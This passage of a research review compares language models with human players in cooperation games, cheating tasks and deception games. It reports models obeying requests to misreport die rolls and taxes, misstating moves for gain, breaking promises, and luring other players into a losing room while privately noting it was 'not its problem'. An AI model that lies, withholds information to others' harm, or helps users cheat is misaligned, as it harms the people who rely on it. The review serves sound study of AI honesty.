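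The effect of reasoning also varies widely between models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that telling one small model, Qwen3-8B, to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time with its thinking mode off and 26.5% with it on. But all the models in those experiments wrote out some reasons for their choices, so turning the mode off didn't remove all reasoning.

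### Repeated games

In repeated games a selfish player can have good reasons to cooperate, so a high cooperation rate is weaker evidence of generosity. The important question is whether models respond as people do when those reasons change. In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of a fixed length with ones in which a die roll after each round determined whether play continued. With a 75% chance of continuing, a game lasts four rounds on average, so he could compare it with a game of exactly four.

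*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated the experiment with six models. The models played one another, and the prompt described them as UCLA undergraduates. The table shows how often people and models cooperated, and the results for two of the models.

| When the game ends | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 37.5% | 0% |
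| After two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 0% |
| After four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% | 30.5% | 1.6% |
| Die, no chance of continuing | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Die, 50% chance | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Die, 75% chance | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% | 0.8% |

The models cooperated at very different rates, although the last row looks like a near-perfect match with human play. Claude 3.5 almost always cooperated, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 almost never did, and only GPT-4o, at 36.6%, was close to the human figure.

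People and models also responded differently to the chance of another round. A game with no chance of continuing is a one-round game, and people treated it as one. Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time when told there would be one round, but always cooperated when told the chance of another was zero. As the chance of continuing rose from zero to 75%, people's cooperation quadrupled, while the models' average barely changed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning future rounds encourages models to cooperate even when there will be none.

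Small models can be even less responsive. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87%. Phi, unlike people, cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

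This is weak evidence of generosity. Gao and Raffo report no significance tests, and they seem to have run each model only once per version. Qwen's perfect record may only reflect the order of the options, since "Blue", the cooperative choice, came first in the prompt. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the options lowered another Qwen model's cooperation by 58 points.

Bin Tareaf's own comparison is more thorough, with 30 runs for nearly all of its 12 open models. In human studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation usually falls between 20% and 50%. Ten of the models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two 7% or less, so all 12 were outside that range.

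In the public goods game, most of the models started like people and then diverged. Eight of the 11 with enough data contributed close to half of their points in the first round, as people do. By the tenth round, people are typically down to about 15%. Seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start, three hadn't changed, and the only one to decline had started at 15%. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that contributes according to what others have given, and it roughly reproduced the human decline, falling from 48% to 7%. The language models' generosity lasted longer than people's in this game, perhaps because they weren't reacting to free riders.

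### Groups that match, individuals that don't

A single model can also match a group's average cooperation without behaving like the group's members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) started from a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a network. In each round, every player made one choice that applied to all their neighbors. The researchers rebuilt the networks with a copy of a language model in each position. They tried nine open models and continued with Meta's Llama 4, whose cooperation came closest to the human level.

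Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as people's did. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and Llama 4 29.1%. Some of this similarity arises because the researchers chose Llama 4 for its fit on that same grid.

Cooperation rates on the grid varied much more among people than among copies of Llama 4, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, about two thirds of people cooperated between 20% and 54% of the time, and about two thirds of the copies between 22% and 36%. Neither varying the randomness of the model's answers nor giving it different characters to play widened the range much. Qwen3, the second-best model, also varied too little to match people.

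The copies also responded to their neighbors differently than people did. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had just done so. On the grid, copies of Llama 4 that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbors cooperated. After cooperating, the copies had a chance of cooperating again that differed from the human one by an average of 39 percentage points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the copies with players that chose at random, which reduced this difference to 25 points.

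Such errors can cancel out in an average and still make a prediction wrong. A researcher might use the simulation to test whether placing cooperative players next to defectors would lead the defectors to cooperate. On this grid, the model could predict it would backfire, when the human data suggest it would help.

### The most recent models

Affonso's April 2026 comparison, the widest of recent models, reports cooperation rates for 25 models in a set of ten-round games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. The rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with human averages of about 37%. The rates show no common trend over time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 was at 48.4%. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over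 successive generations.

The last round is a better test of generosity than earlier rounds, because the other player can no longer retaliate. People cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish player protecting a reputation would.

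These numbers show only roughly how the models compare with people. The human average for the prisoner's dilemma comes from one-shot games, and the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once. Their opponents were simple programs, some of which always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so a different mix of programs would have changed its overall rate considerably. But the opponents don't fully explain the gap between it and GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

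Comparisons of 2026's frontier models with human play are hard to find. *M3-BENCH* (2026) reports scores for people as well as for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. *BehaviorBench* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tests how well they predict people's choices in games. A model could correctly predict that a person will keep all the money and still give half away when it plays the game itself.

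## Live play in the laboratory: who breaks cooperation first?

Most of the models in the last section played against programs, other models or copies of themselves. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) paired a model with people instead. In two British university laboratories, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. 180 of them played against GPT-5.2, OpenAI's reasoning model from December 2025, and knew that they were playing an AI. The other 54 played one another.

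### Why a selfish player might cooperate

Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each person played seven games, 30 rounds in all, with a new human partner or a fresh copy of the model each time. Participants received a £5 fee plus 8 pence for each point they earned in one randomly chosen game.

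Cooperation can be in a selfish player's interest here. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Defecting against this partner gains 7 points now (37 instead of 30) and loses 13 in every later round (17 instead of 30). If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

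13 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

When each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, four more rounds follow on average. If both players use grim trigger, a player who defects gains 7 points immediately but loses an average of 52 over the later rounds. Neither player has a reason to defect, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with someone who always defects earns nothing instead of 17 points. A selfish player's best choice therefore depends on what they expect their partner to do. If the partner plays grim trigger, a player expects 150 points from playing grim trigger too and 105 from always defecting. If the partner always defects, the player expects 68 points from grim trigger and 85 from always defecting. If these are the partner's only two possible strategies, grim trigger is the better choice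 when the chance that the partner plays it is above 17/62, or about 27%. A short conversation might give a player that much confidence in their partner.

### Cooperation with and without chat

Anwar and Georgalos ran four treatments. Three paired people with GPT-5.2 and varied how often they could chat with it. In the fourth, people chatted with each other. The table shows how often participants cooperated and how often both players in a pair cooperated.

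| Partner and chat | People | Cooperated, first rounds | Cooperated, all rounds | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 72 | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% | 69% |

A single chat raised people's cooperation with the model by 35 points, and further chats added less than one point. People cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, but the evidence for this gap is much weaker. If the partner made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20 (p = 0.051). In the last three games the gap was only 3 points, which chance could easily produce.

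The two groups differed in more than their partners. The human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster and had at least two minutes, to allow for server delays. A safe conclusion is that people who could talk to the model cooperated with it about as often as human pairs did with each other, and possibly more often.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, concluded that people don't trust AI the way they trust other humans. It had no human pairs of its own, so it compared the people who played GPT-5.2 with archived data from a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler that used the same payoffs. People in that experiment cooperated 90% of the time when they could chat before every round, and the people who played GPT-5.2 seemed to be holding back by comparison. The new human pairs cooperated only 76% of the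 time, and the current version drops that conclusion. If anything, the archived game was harder, since it randomly misreported one choice in ten and paid the players accordingly. The GPT-5.2 treatment thus looked worse than human play when compared with the archived data and slightly better when compared with the new pairs, even though both groups of people had played nearly the same game.

### Who defected first

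Live play shows two things at once: how the model behaves and how people treat it. The last column of the table mixes them. Both players cooperated 14 points more often in the AI pairs than in the human pairs, although the people themselves cooperated only 8 points more. The rest of the difference comes from the partner. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a rough measure of how often a person cooperated and the partner didn't. With chat before every round, this happened in about 2% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 7% with another person. (The figures are only rough because the two columns average the rounds slightly differently.)

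The model's overall cooperation rate depends on its partners, as it did with Affonso's programs, but its first moves don't. GPT-5.2 cooperated on the first move in at least about 90% of games in every treatment, with or without chat. People's first moves varied a great deal between treatments, so the effect of chat on first moves came almost entirely from changes in what people did.

When cooperation broke down, the person usually defected first. Without chat, it broke down in 64% of games (243 of 378). The person defected first in 242 of those and GPT-5.2 in one. With one chat before each game, cooperation broke down in 27% of games. The person defected first in 81.5% of those and GPT-5.2 in about 13%, and in the rest both presumably defected in the same round. GPT-5.2 therefore broke cooperation first in 3% to 4% of all games with one chat. With chat before every round, it did so in about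 1% of games.

People who defected first were usually worse off for it. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. Its play mostly fitted tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so a person could get it to cooperate again by cooperating themselves. Some people seem to have learned this. In the treatment without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

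Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best described people's choices. Without chat, constant defection best described 40% of people and grim trigger another 40%. One chat per game nearly eliminated constant defection and raised grim trigger to 56%. When people could chat before every round, unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the model (40%), while tit for tat was the most common against another person (also 40%). They conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

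The experiment could not provide enough evidence for that conclusion. Someone who always cooperates and someone who plays tit for tat make identical choices until the partner defects. In the AI treatment with chat before every round, only 16% of rounds came after any defection, and the first defection was nearly always the person's own, so people had few chances to show whether they would retaliate. The difference in unconditional cooperation, 40% with the model and 15% with people, was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

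### Whose promises, and whose threats?

Anwar and Georgalos used a rule-based program to classify the players' messages, then compared the messages with the choices that followed. In the AI treatments, players kept their promises to cooperate if their partner did in 94% of cases after a single chat and 98% with chat before every round. They carried out only half of the 108 threats to punish defection that the researchers could check.

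GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all of the statements behind these figures, although the paper presents the figures as evidence about its participants and even suggests that people feel bound by promises they make to a machine. In the treatment with chat before every round, 64% of the model's contributions contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of people's. The model made about 544 threats and 510 conditional promises, while people made about 14 and 10. The 98% and the 50% are therefore follow-through rates for GPT-5.2, and people made too few statements to calculate comparable rates for them.

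People playing each other made no conditional promises or threats. Half of their contributions to the chat were two words or shorter, and many simply announced a choice. After a plain commitment of this kind, they cooperated 85% of the time. This isn't comparable with the model's 98% for conditional promises, which are easier to keep because they only count once the partner has met the condition. In the AI chats, the two sides together cooperated after 88.5% of plain commitments, and the model made nearly four fifths of those commitments. Even if the people always cooperated after theirs, the model must have cooperated after at least 85% of its own. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was about as reliable as people or better. The measure may understate its reliability, because some of its commitments may have announced a defection that it then carried out.

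The 50% for threats is also uncertain. The check covers messages sent just after the partner defected, and tests whether the player defected in the next round. A model that warned "don't do that again" and gave the person another chance would apparently count as bluffing. When two human coders classified a sample of the messages, the rate was 61%, based on only 23 cases.

Even the promises GPT-5.2 kept are limited evidence of honesty, because keeping them was also the more profitable choice. A player who promised to cooperate and then defected would have gained 7 points but risked earning less in later rounds.

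### GPT-4's refusal to forgive

OpenAI's older GPT-4, from 2023, responded much more harshly to a single defection. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had it play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, and a lone defector earned 10. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. Cooperating throughout would have earned it 72 points and the program 82, so its defections raised its own score by 18 and lowered the program's by 72.

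Renaming or reordering the options made little difference. When told that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. But it started cooperating again when told that its partner sometimes makes mistakes, information that also makes people more forgiving.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play GPT-4 online, without chat. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game, in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. The study compared ordinary GPT-4 with a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, people and the predicting version cooperated with each other slightly more often than people and ordinary GPT-4 did, but the people earned no more. In the coordination game, the predicting version matched people's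 choices more often, and their scores were higher. Participants were also more likely to take this version for a human.

Participants were told that their partner might be a person or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4. The experiment can show that a prompt changes how well people and GPT-4 get along, but it had no human pairs, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was a better or worse partner than a person.

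GPT-5.2 looks more forgiving than GPT-4, but Akata and colleagues announced the number of rounds in GPT-4's game. Two selfish players who know which round is last would defect in it, since the other player can't respond afterward. They would then defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after a defection was at least consistent with that logic. In the game with GPT-5.2, another round was always likely, so returning to cooperation could increase a player's total payoff.

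### The machine penalty

In experiments where participants made decisions without a conversation, people have often treated machines worse than they treat each other. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest, with 3,552 people online, for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In some pairings an AI decided for the other participant, who still bore the consequences. An earlier version, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reports that people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 57% of the time when a human decided for the other side and 49% when the AI did. In a trust game, 73% trusted the other side when a human decided and 62% when the AI did.

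Participants expected the AI to be slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than a person, rating it 2.08 on a 0–4 scale, compared with 2.25 for people. This may explain much of the penalty, since cooperating with a player who is likely to defect is risky. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, notes that the penalty vanished when participants were unsure whether a person or an AI was deciding.

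Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels (2025) for the same penalty and for the finding that language models cooperate more than people do. These results are compatible, since a model can cooperate more than a person does and still receive less cooperation.

People may defect to exploit a partner as well as out of distrust. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated about equally often with humans (52%) and AI agents (49%), a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also reported what they expected their partner to do. Of those who defected against a human, 29.5% expected the human to cooperate and so were knowingly taking advantage, compared with 40.6% of those who defected against an AI. As a share of all participants, about 14% exploited a human and 21% exploited an AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and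 Machines* (2026), a review of such research, links this to earlier findings that people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

Conversation seems to help. In 2018, before the current language models, Crandall and colleagues found that letting a program send prewritten messages roughly doubled the rate at which it and people cooperated with each other. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov report that people cooperated with language models at high rates, and more when they could communicate with them, including in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Nobody can punish a defection in a one-shot game, so the effect of talk can't depend entirely on fear of retaliation. But talk also raises cooperation between people, so a rise in cooperation with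 models doesn't by itself mean that people now cooperate with them as much as with each other.

### What may reconcile the findings

One explanation is that a conversation replaces people's vague expectations about machines with a specific one about their partner. Participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues had only their general opinion of AI to rely on. In the chats, GPT-5.2 nearly always told participants that it would cooperate if they did, and usually told them what it would do if they didn't. In a game where 27% confidence is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, such a message could easily persuade people to cooperate. This would also explain why the first chat produced nearly all of the effect.

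Repetition may discourage the other motive, exploiting a machine because it causes no guilt. A person can do this safely in a one-shot game but loses money by it in a repeated game against a partner that copies defections. The review mentions an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. Repetition can't be enough by itself, though, because GPT-5.2 also punished defection in the treatment without chat, and people there still cooperated only half the time.

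This 49% may not reflect a machine penalty at all. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that it does and that communication removed the penalty, but they had no human pairs without chat, so nobody knows how often people from the same student population would have cooperated with each other. Human pairs in the archived data cooperated only 26% of the time, though random errors made cooperation riskier in that game. If human pairs in the Birmingham laboratory would also have cooperated less than 49% of the time without chat, there was no penalty for chat to remove.

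The missing treatment would settle that question, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the partner's label from the effect of its behavior. GPT-5.2 was a machine, and it also behaved differently from a human partner, writing long messages and almost never defecting unprovoked. An experimenter could separate the two effects by varying what participants believe about their partner while keeping its behavior the same. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) suggests what this experiment might find. In groups whose members saw only anonymous totals, the group's behavior predicted cooperation, but the partner's label didn't.

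Such an experiment would also need more than one model, because a person paired with one of the habitual defectors in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would have had good reason to stop cooperating, regardless of their views on machines.

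## Tasks in which lying pays: die rolls, private information and public promises

GPT-5.2 kept nearly all the promises it made in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but keeping them also earned it more points. Honesty is easier to measure in tasks where lying earns the player more than telling the truth. Economists have given people such tasks for about twenty years, and researchers now give versions of them to language models.

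### How often people lie for money

If people are paid more for reporting a higher roll of a fair six-sided die, honest people should report 3.5 on average, and people who lie whenever it pays should always report a six. Most groups average much closer to 3.5. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experiments with similar tasks and found that people give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying. In the die task, that would mean an average report of about 4.1.

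The economist Uri Gneezy used a sender-receiver game instead of a die roll. The sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more and can tell the truth or lie about it. In Gneezy's 2005 experiment, 36% of senders lied when they gained $1 and the receiver lost $1. The share fell to 17% when the receiver lost $10 instead, and rose to 52% when the sender also gained $10. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) pooled 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* and also found that dishonesty depends on the size of the reward and on whether the lie hurts someone else. Anyone who claims that a model lies more than people do therefore has to specify the payoffs.

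### The same instructions for people and machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and language models the same instructions to cheat and compared how many obeyed. They first measured how honestly people reported for themselves. Each participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. About 95% of participants reported honestly. People tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private, presumably because the experimenter can check their reports.

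Other participants had a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write a rule for each number. This fell to about 50% when they chose a set of example reports to train the program, and to about 15% when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The 15% figure may overstate the dishonesty, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the people who wrote rules had to spell out every false report, and they still cheated more than those who reported for themselves.

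For the comparison with language models, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, some for a human agent and some for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of agent. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 other people, who earned money for following them, and to GPT-4. They later added three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The agents didn't know whether the instructions were written for a person or a chatbot.

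People and models nearly always reported honestly when instructed to. When instructed to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, people obeyed about 40% of the time, Llama 3.3 79% and the other three models 98%.

In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income. They paid a 35% tax on the income they declared, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 kept 65 cents after declaring it all, or the whole dollar after declaring nothing. People again wrote instructions, which 869 human agents and the machines carried out. The table shows what the agents did when the instructions asked for complete honesty or for full cheating (declaring nothing).

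| Instruction and agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest: people | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Be honest: machines | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Cheat fully: people | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Cheat fully: machines | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When instructed to cheat fully, machines obeyed more than twice as often as people did. In both groups, 35% declared all the income despite the instruction. Many people compromised by hiding only part of the income, which machines rarely did.

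Köbis and colleagues also tested whether reminders, which they call guardrails, would stop the models from misreporting die rolls. One reminder was that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. Another was that reporting a die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty, and the strictest was that the model was not permitted to misreport a roll under any circumstances. The researchers put each reminder either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's instructions.

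In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating with five of them and stopped only when the strict ban came at the end of the user's instructions. In the tax task, any reminder at the end of the user's instructions made all the models except Llama mostly honest. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a reminder, so a company would have to insert it automatically and write a separate one for each kind of cheating it could foresee. The human agents received no reminders, so the experiment can't show whether reminders would have affected people more or less than the models.

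### Obeying a request and choosing to lie

When a model reports ten sixes because its user asked for them, it is carrying out the user's decision to lie. A tax office could use the model's compliance rate to estimate how much help a dishonest taxpayer could get. To find out what the model would choose, an experimenter would have to show it the rolls and the pay scale and let it decide what to report. The 95% honesty rate comes from people who made that decision themselves, so it isn't comparable with the models' 79% and 98% compliance with requests to cheat.

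The first two rows of the tax table give the closest evidence on whether agents chose to lie. When the instructions asked for honesty, about 5% of machines and 11% of people declared less than the full amount. The machines therefore showed no sign of adding lies of their own, but this is a weak test of whether a model would lie without such an instruction. Some of the human agents may also have under-declared by mistake.

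The models obeyed more often even though only the human agents lost a bonus by refusing. Köbis and colleagues argue that people, unlike machines, feel moral discomfort when they lie for someone else. But the models cheated less in the tax task than in the die-roll task, possibly because tax evasion is a familiar wrong, while misreporting a die roll for a few cents looks like a harmless exercise.

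A user may give a model a goal that lying would serve without mentioning lying, so the model has to choose whether to lie. Three experiments put models in this position by having them play games in which deception could earn them points, but none had human players.

### Announcing one move and making another

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models, from GPT-3.5 to small reasoning models of 2025. The model chose a move, then sent the other player a message in its own words, and the other player moved last. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which each player picks A or B. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. If the model is the player who wins on a match, it can pick A and write that it picked B. If the other player believes this, they will pick A to differ, and the model will win.

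Every model misstated its move at least some of the time. To test whether the models did this because it paid, Taylor and Bergen included two versions of the game in which a lie could gain nothing. In one, every outcome paid zero. In the other, the partner had already moved when the model wrote its message, so a lie could not change the result. Each model played each version of the game 144 times. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their move significantly more often when a lie could pay than in either of these two versions.

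A comparison with Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, gave a weaker result, with only four models misstating their move significantly more often in Matching Pennies. When models misstated their move in Stag Hunt, they usually announced the risky cooperative option and took the safe one (244 trials, compared with 66 in which they did the reverse). Taking the safe option protects a model if its partner doesn't cooperate, so misstatements could serve its interests in this game too.

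In Matching Pennies, even the most deceptive models misstated their move only about half the time, as would selfish players who expect each other to be selfish. With two possible moves, a message that is false half the time gives the partner no information. A model that wrote its messages at random would also be wrong half the time, but its messages wouldn't become more accurate when the payoffs dropped to zero.

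The reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Mistral Small misstated their moves much more often in the competitive game than the ordinary versions did. Across models, those with higher scores on reasoning tests tended to show a larger increase in misstatements when lying was advantageous, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of six comparisons. These results resemble Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning lowers cooperation, but reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training, which could explain why they misstated their moves more often.

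The reminder "lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misstatements in eight models. It eliminated misstatements in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misstated its moves fairly often.

Gneezy found that people also lie more when they have more to gain, so the models' response to the payoffs is, if anything, a similarity with people. But his percentages can't substitute for a human comparison group in Matching Pennies, because his receivers didn't know the payoffs and so had less reason to suspect the sender. Players who know they are in direct competition may expect lies and feel less guilty about telling them.

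### Promises that the models didn't make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rates ranged from 29.4% for a small Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6%. Each model played six one-shot games in groups of three to five, with instructions to maximize its payout.

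The researchers assigned these promises to the models. They went through every possible combination of announcements and told the model, for example, that it had publicly announced a contribution of three tokens. This gave every model the same opportunities to deviate, but it also helped determine how often a promise would be worth breaking. In the public goods game, contributing nothing pays best, whatever anyone has announced. A player that follows the instruction to maximize its payout keeps an announcement of zero and breaks all the others, from one token to five. If each announcement is equally frequent, this player breaks 83% of its promises.

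Some of the broken promises did no harm. For example, if two players announce that they will volunteer for a job that needs only one, one of them can back out and gain while the job still gets done. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could profit without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when profiting meant hurting it. The 56.6% also includes cases in which a player took fewer fish than announced and saved a shared lake from collapse.

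A judge model, GPT-5.1, read the models' reasoning for 20,428 broken promises. In most cases it found little or no sign that the model recognized it was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models pursued the payoff without reflection. The models may instead have treated the announcement as one more detail of the scenario, since they hadn't written it.

Shi and colleagues expect that models which break promises assigned to them would also break promises they make themselves. GPT-5.2 mostly kept the promises it made itself, but that was in a repeated game. Running the same test on people would show whether they keep assigned promises. If people given a card stating what they have announced ignored it as often as the models did, which is possible, the 56.6% figure would not be evidence that models are less reliable than people.

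### Keeping quiet about the death room

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had models write their own messages and classified the models' behavior as deceptive in 73% of games. In each game, four models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and a player who enters the fourth, the death room, loses one point. A player alone in a food room earns 2 points, two who share earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. One player, the informed agent, receives a private message naming the death room. The prompt tells all players to maximize their own score and, unlike the rules of Mafia, does not assign anyone to deceive.

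The informed agent has a reason to keep the secret. If everyone avoids the death room, four players must fit into three food rooms, and their best possible scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which total 6 points and average 1.5. If one player enters the death room and the others take a food room each, those three each earn 2 points and the fourth loses 1, for a total of 5. Keeping the secret therefore gains the informed agent about half a point on average and lowers the group's total by one.

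A separate test with the open model Qwen3.6-27B produced a similar figure. Two methods of making the model more honest, one of which changed its internal activity and the other its training, cut its deception rate from 86% to 0% and 6%. Its average score fell from 1.80 to 1.27 and 1.37. (Some of this loss may have come from the other players' faster responses, or from side effects of the methods.)

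In the main experiment, eight models from 2026 each played the informed agent in 49 games. Casey and colleagues counted an informed agent as deceptive if it neither shared what it knew nor used it to help the others, so an agent could count as deceptive by staying silent. Their published counts also allow a narrower definition that excludes the category they call "withheld".

| Informed model | Deceptive as published | Deceptive without "withheld" |
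|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 33% |
| All games | 73% | 42% |

The narrower definition changes the ranking as well as the total. Grok 4.6 matched Claude Opus 5 under the published definition, but deceived a third as often as Claude under the narrower one. The 42% is probably too low because "withheld" also covers agents that endorsed another player's plan to send someone into the death room. In a further 7% of games, the informed agent combined honest hints with deceptive acts. These games are included in neither column.

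Nearly all of the 42% is luring, in which the informed agent proposes the death room to another player. In one game, Claude Opus 5 claimed a safe room for itself and suggested that the others take one room each, which put a player in the death room. It had written in a private notes field that whoever took that room would die but that this was not its problem. Most people would call the proposal deceptive because it presented the death room as being as good as the others, even though it contained no false statement. Only 4 of the 392 games are labeled as a false statement or a false offer, but the number could be higher because each game gets only one label and a game labeled as luring may also contain a false statement.

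Silence is harder to classify because, as with the seller of a used car, whether it is deceptive depends on what the player owed the others, and the prompt described the information as private. In another version of the game, all players knew that one of them had the information but not which one. Deception in the broad sense fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games labeled for a false statement rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

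The labels came from three judge models that read the messages without knowing who was informed, and fixed rules combined their answers. Three people checked a sample of 24 games and agreed with the resulting category 85% of the time on average. Game outcomes would have been a poor substitute for these labels, because even when the informed agent named the death room outright, at least one other player entered it in 81% of games, often after challenging the warning.

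The study had no human players, so the 73% can't be compared with a human rate. A human version would need longer rounds, because the models had only 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to vote. It could also test whether people respond more than models do to the harm a lie causes. When Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed substantially, falling from 100% to 76%. In Gneezy's experiment, people lied less than half as often when the same lie cost the receiver $10 instead of $1.

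## Negotiation with people and models at the table

No people played in the experiments where models decided for themselves whether to mislead someone for points. Bargaining research comes closer to a direct comparison, because people and models have negotiated with each other in games where players can say anything without penalty and can gain by misleading the other side. But lies are harder to count in these games because a negotiator's plans stay hidden unless the negotiator writes them down.

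### Alliances in a war game

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller version of the board game Risk for four players. Ten of the board's 12 territories form four regions, and the other two control movement between diagonally opposite regions. Each player has a secret objective to hold two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

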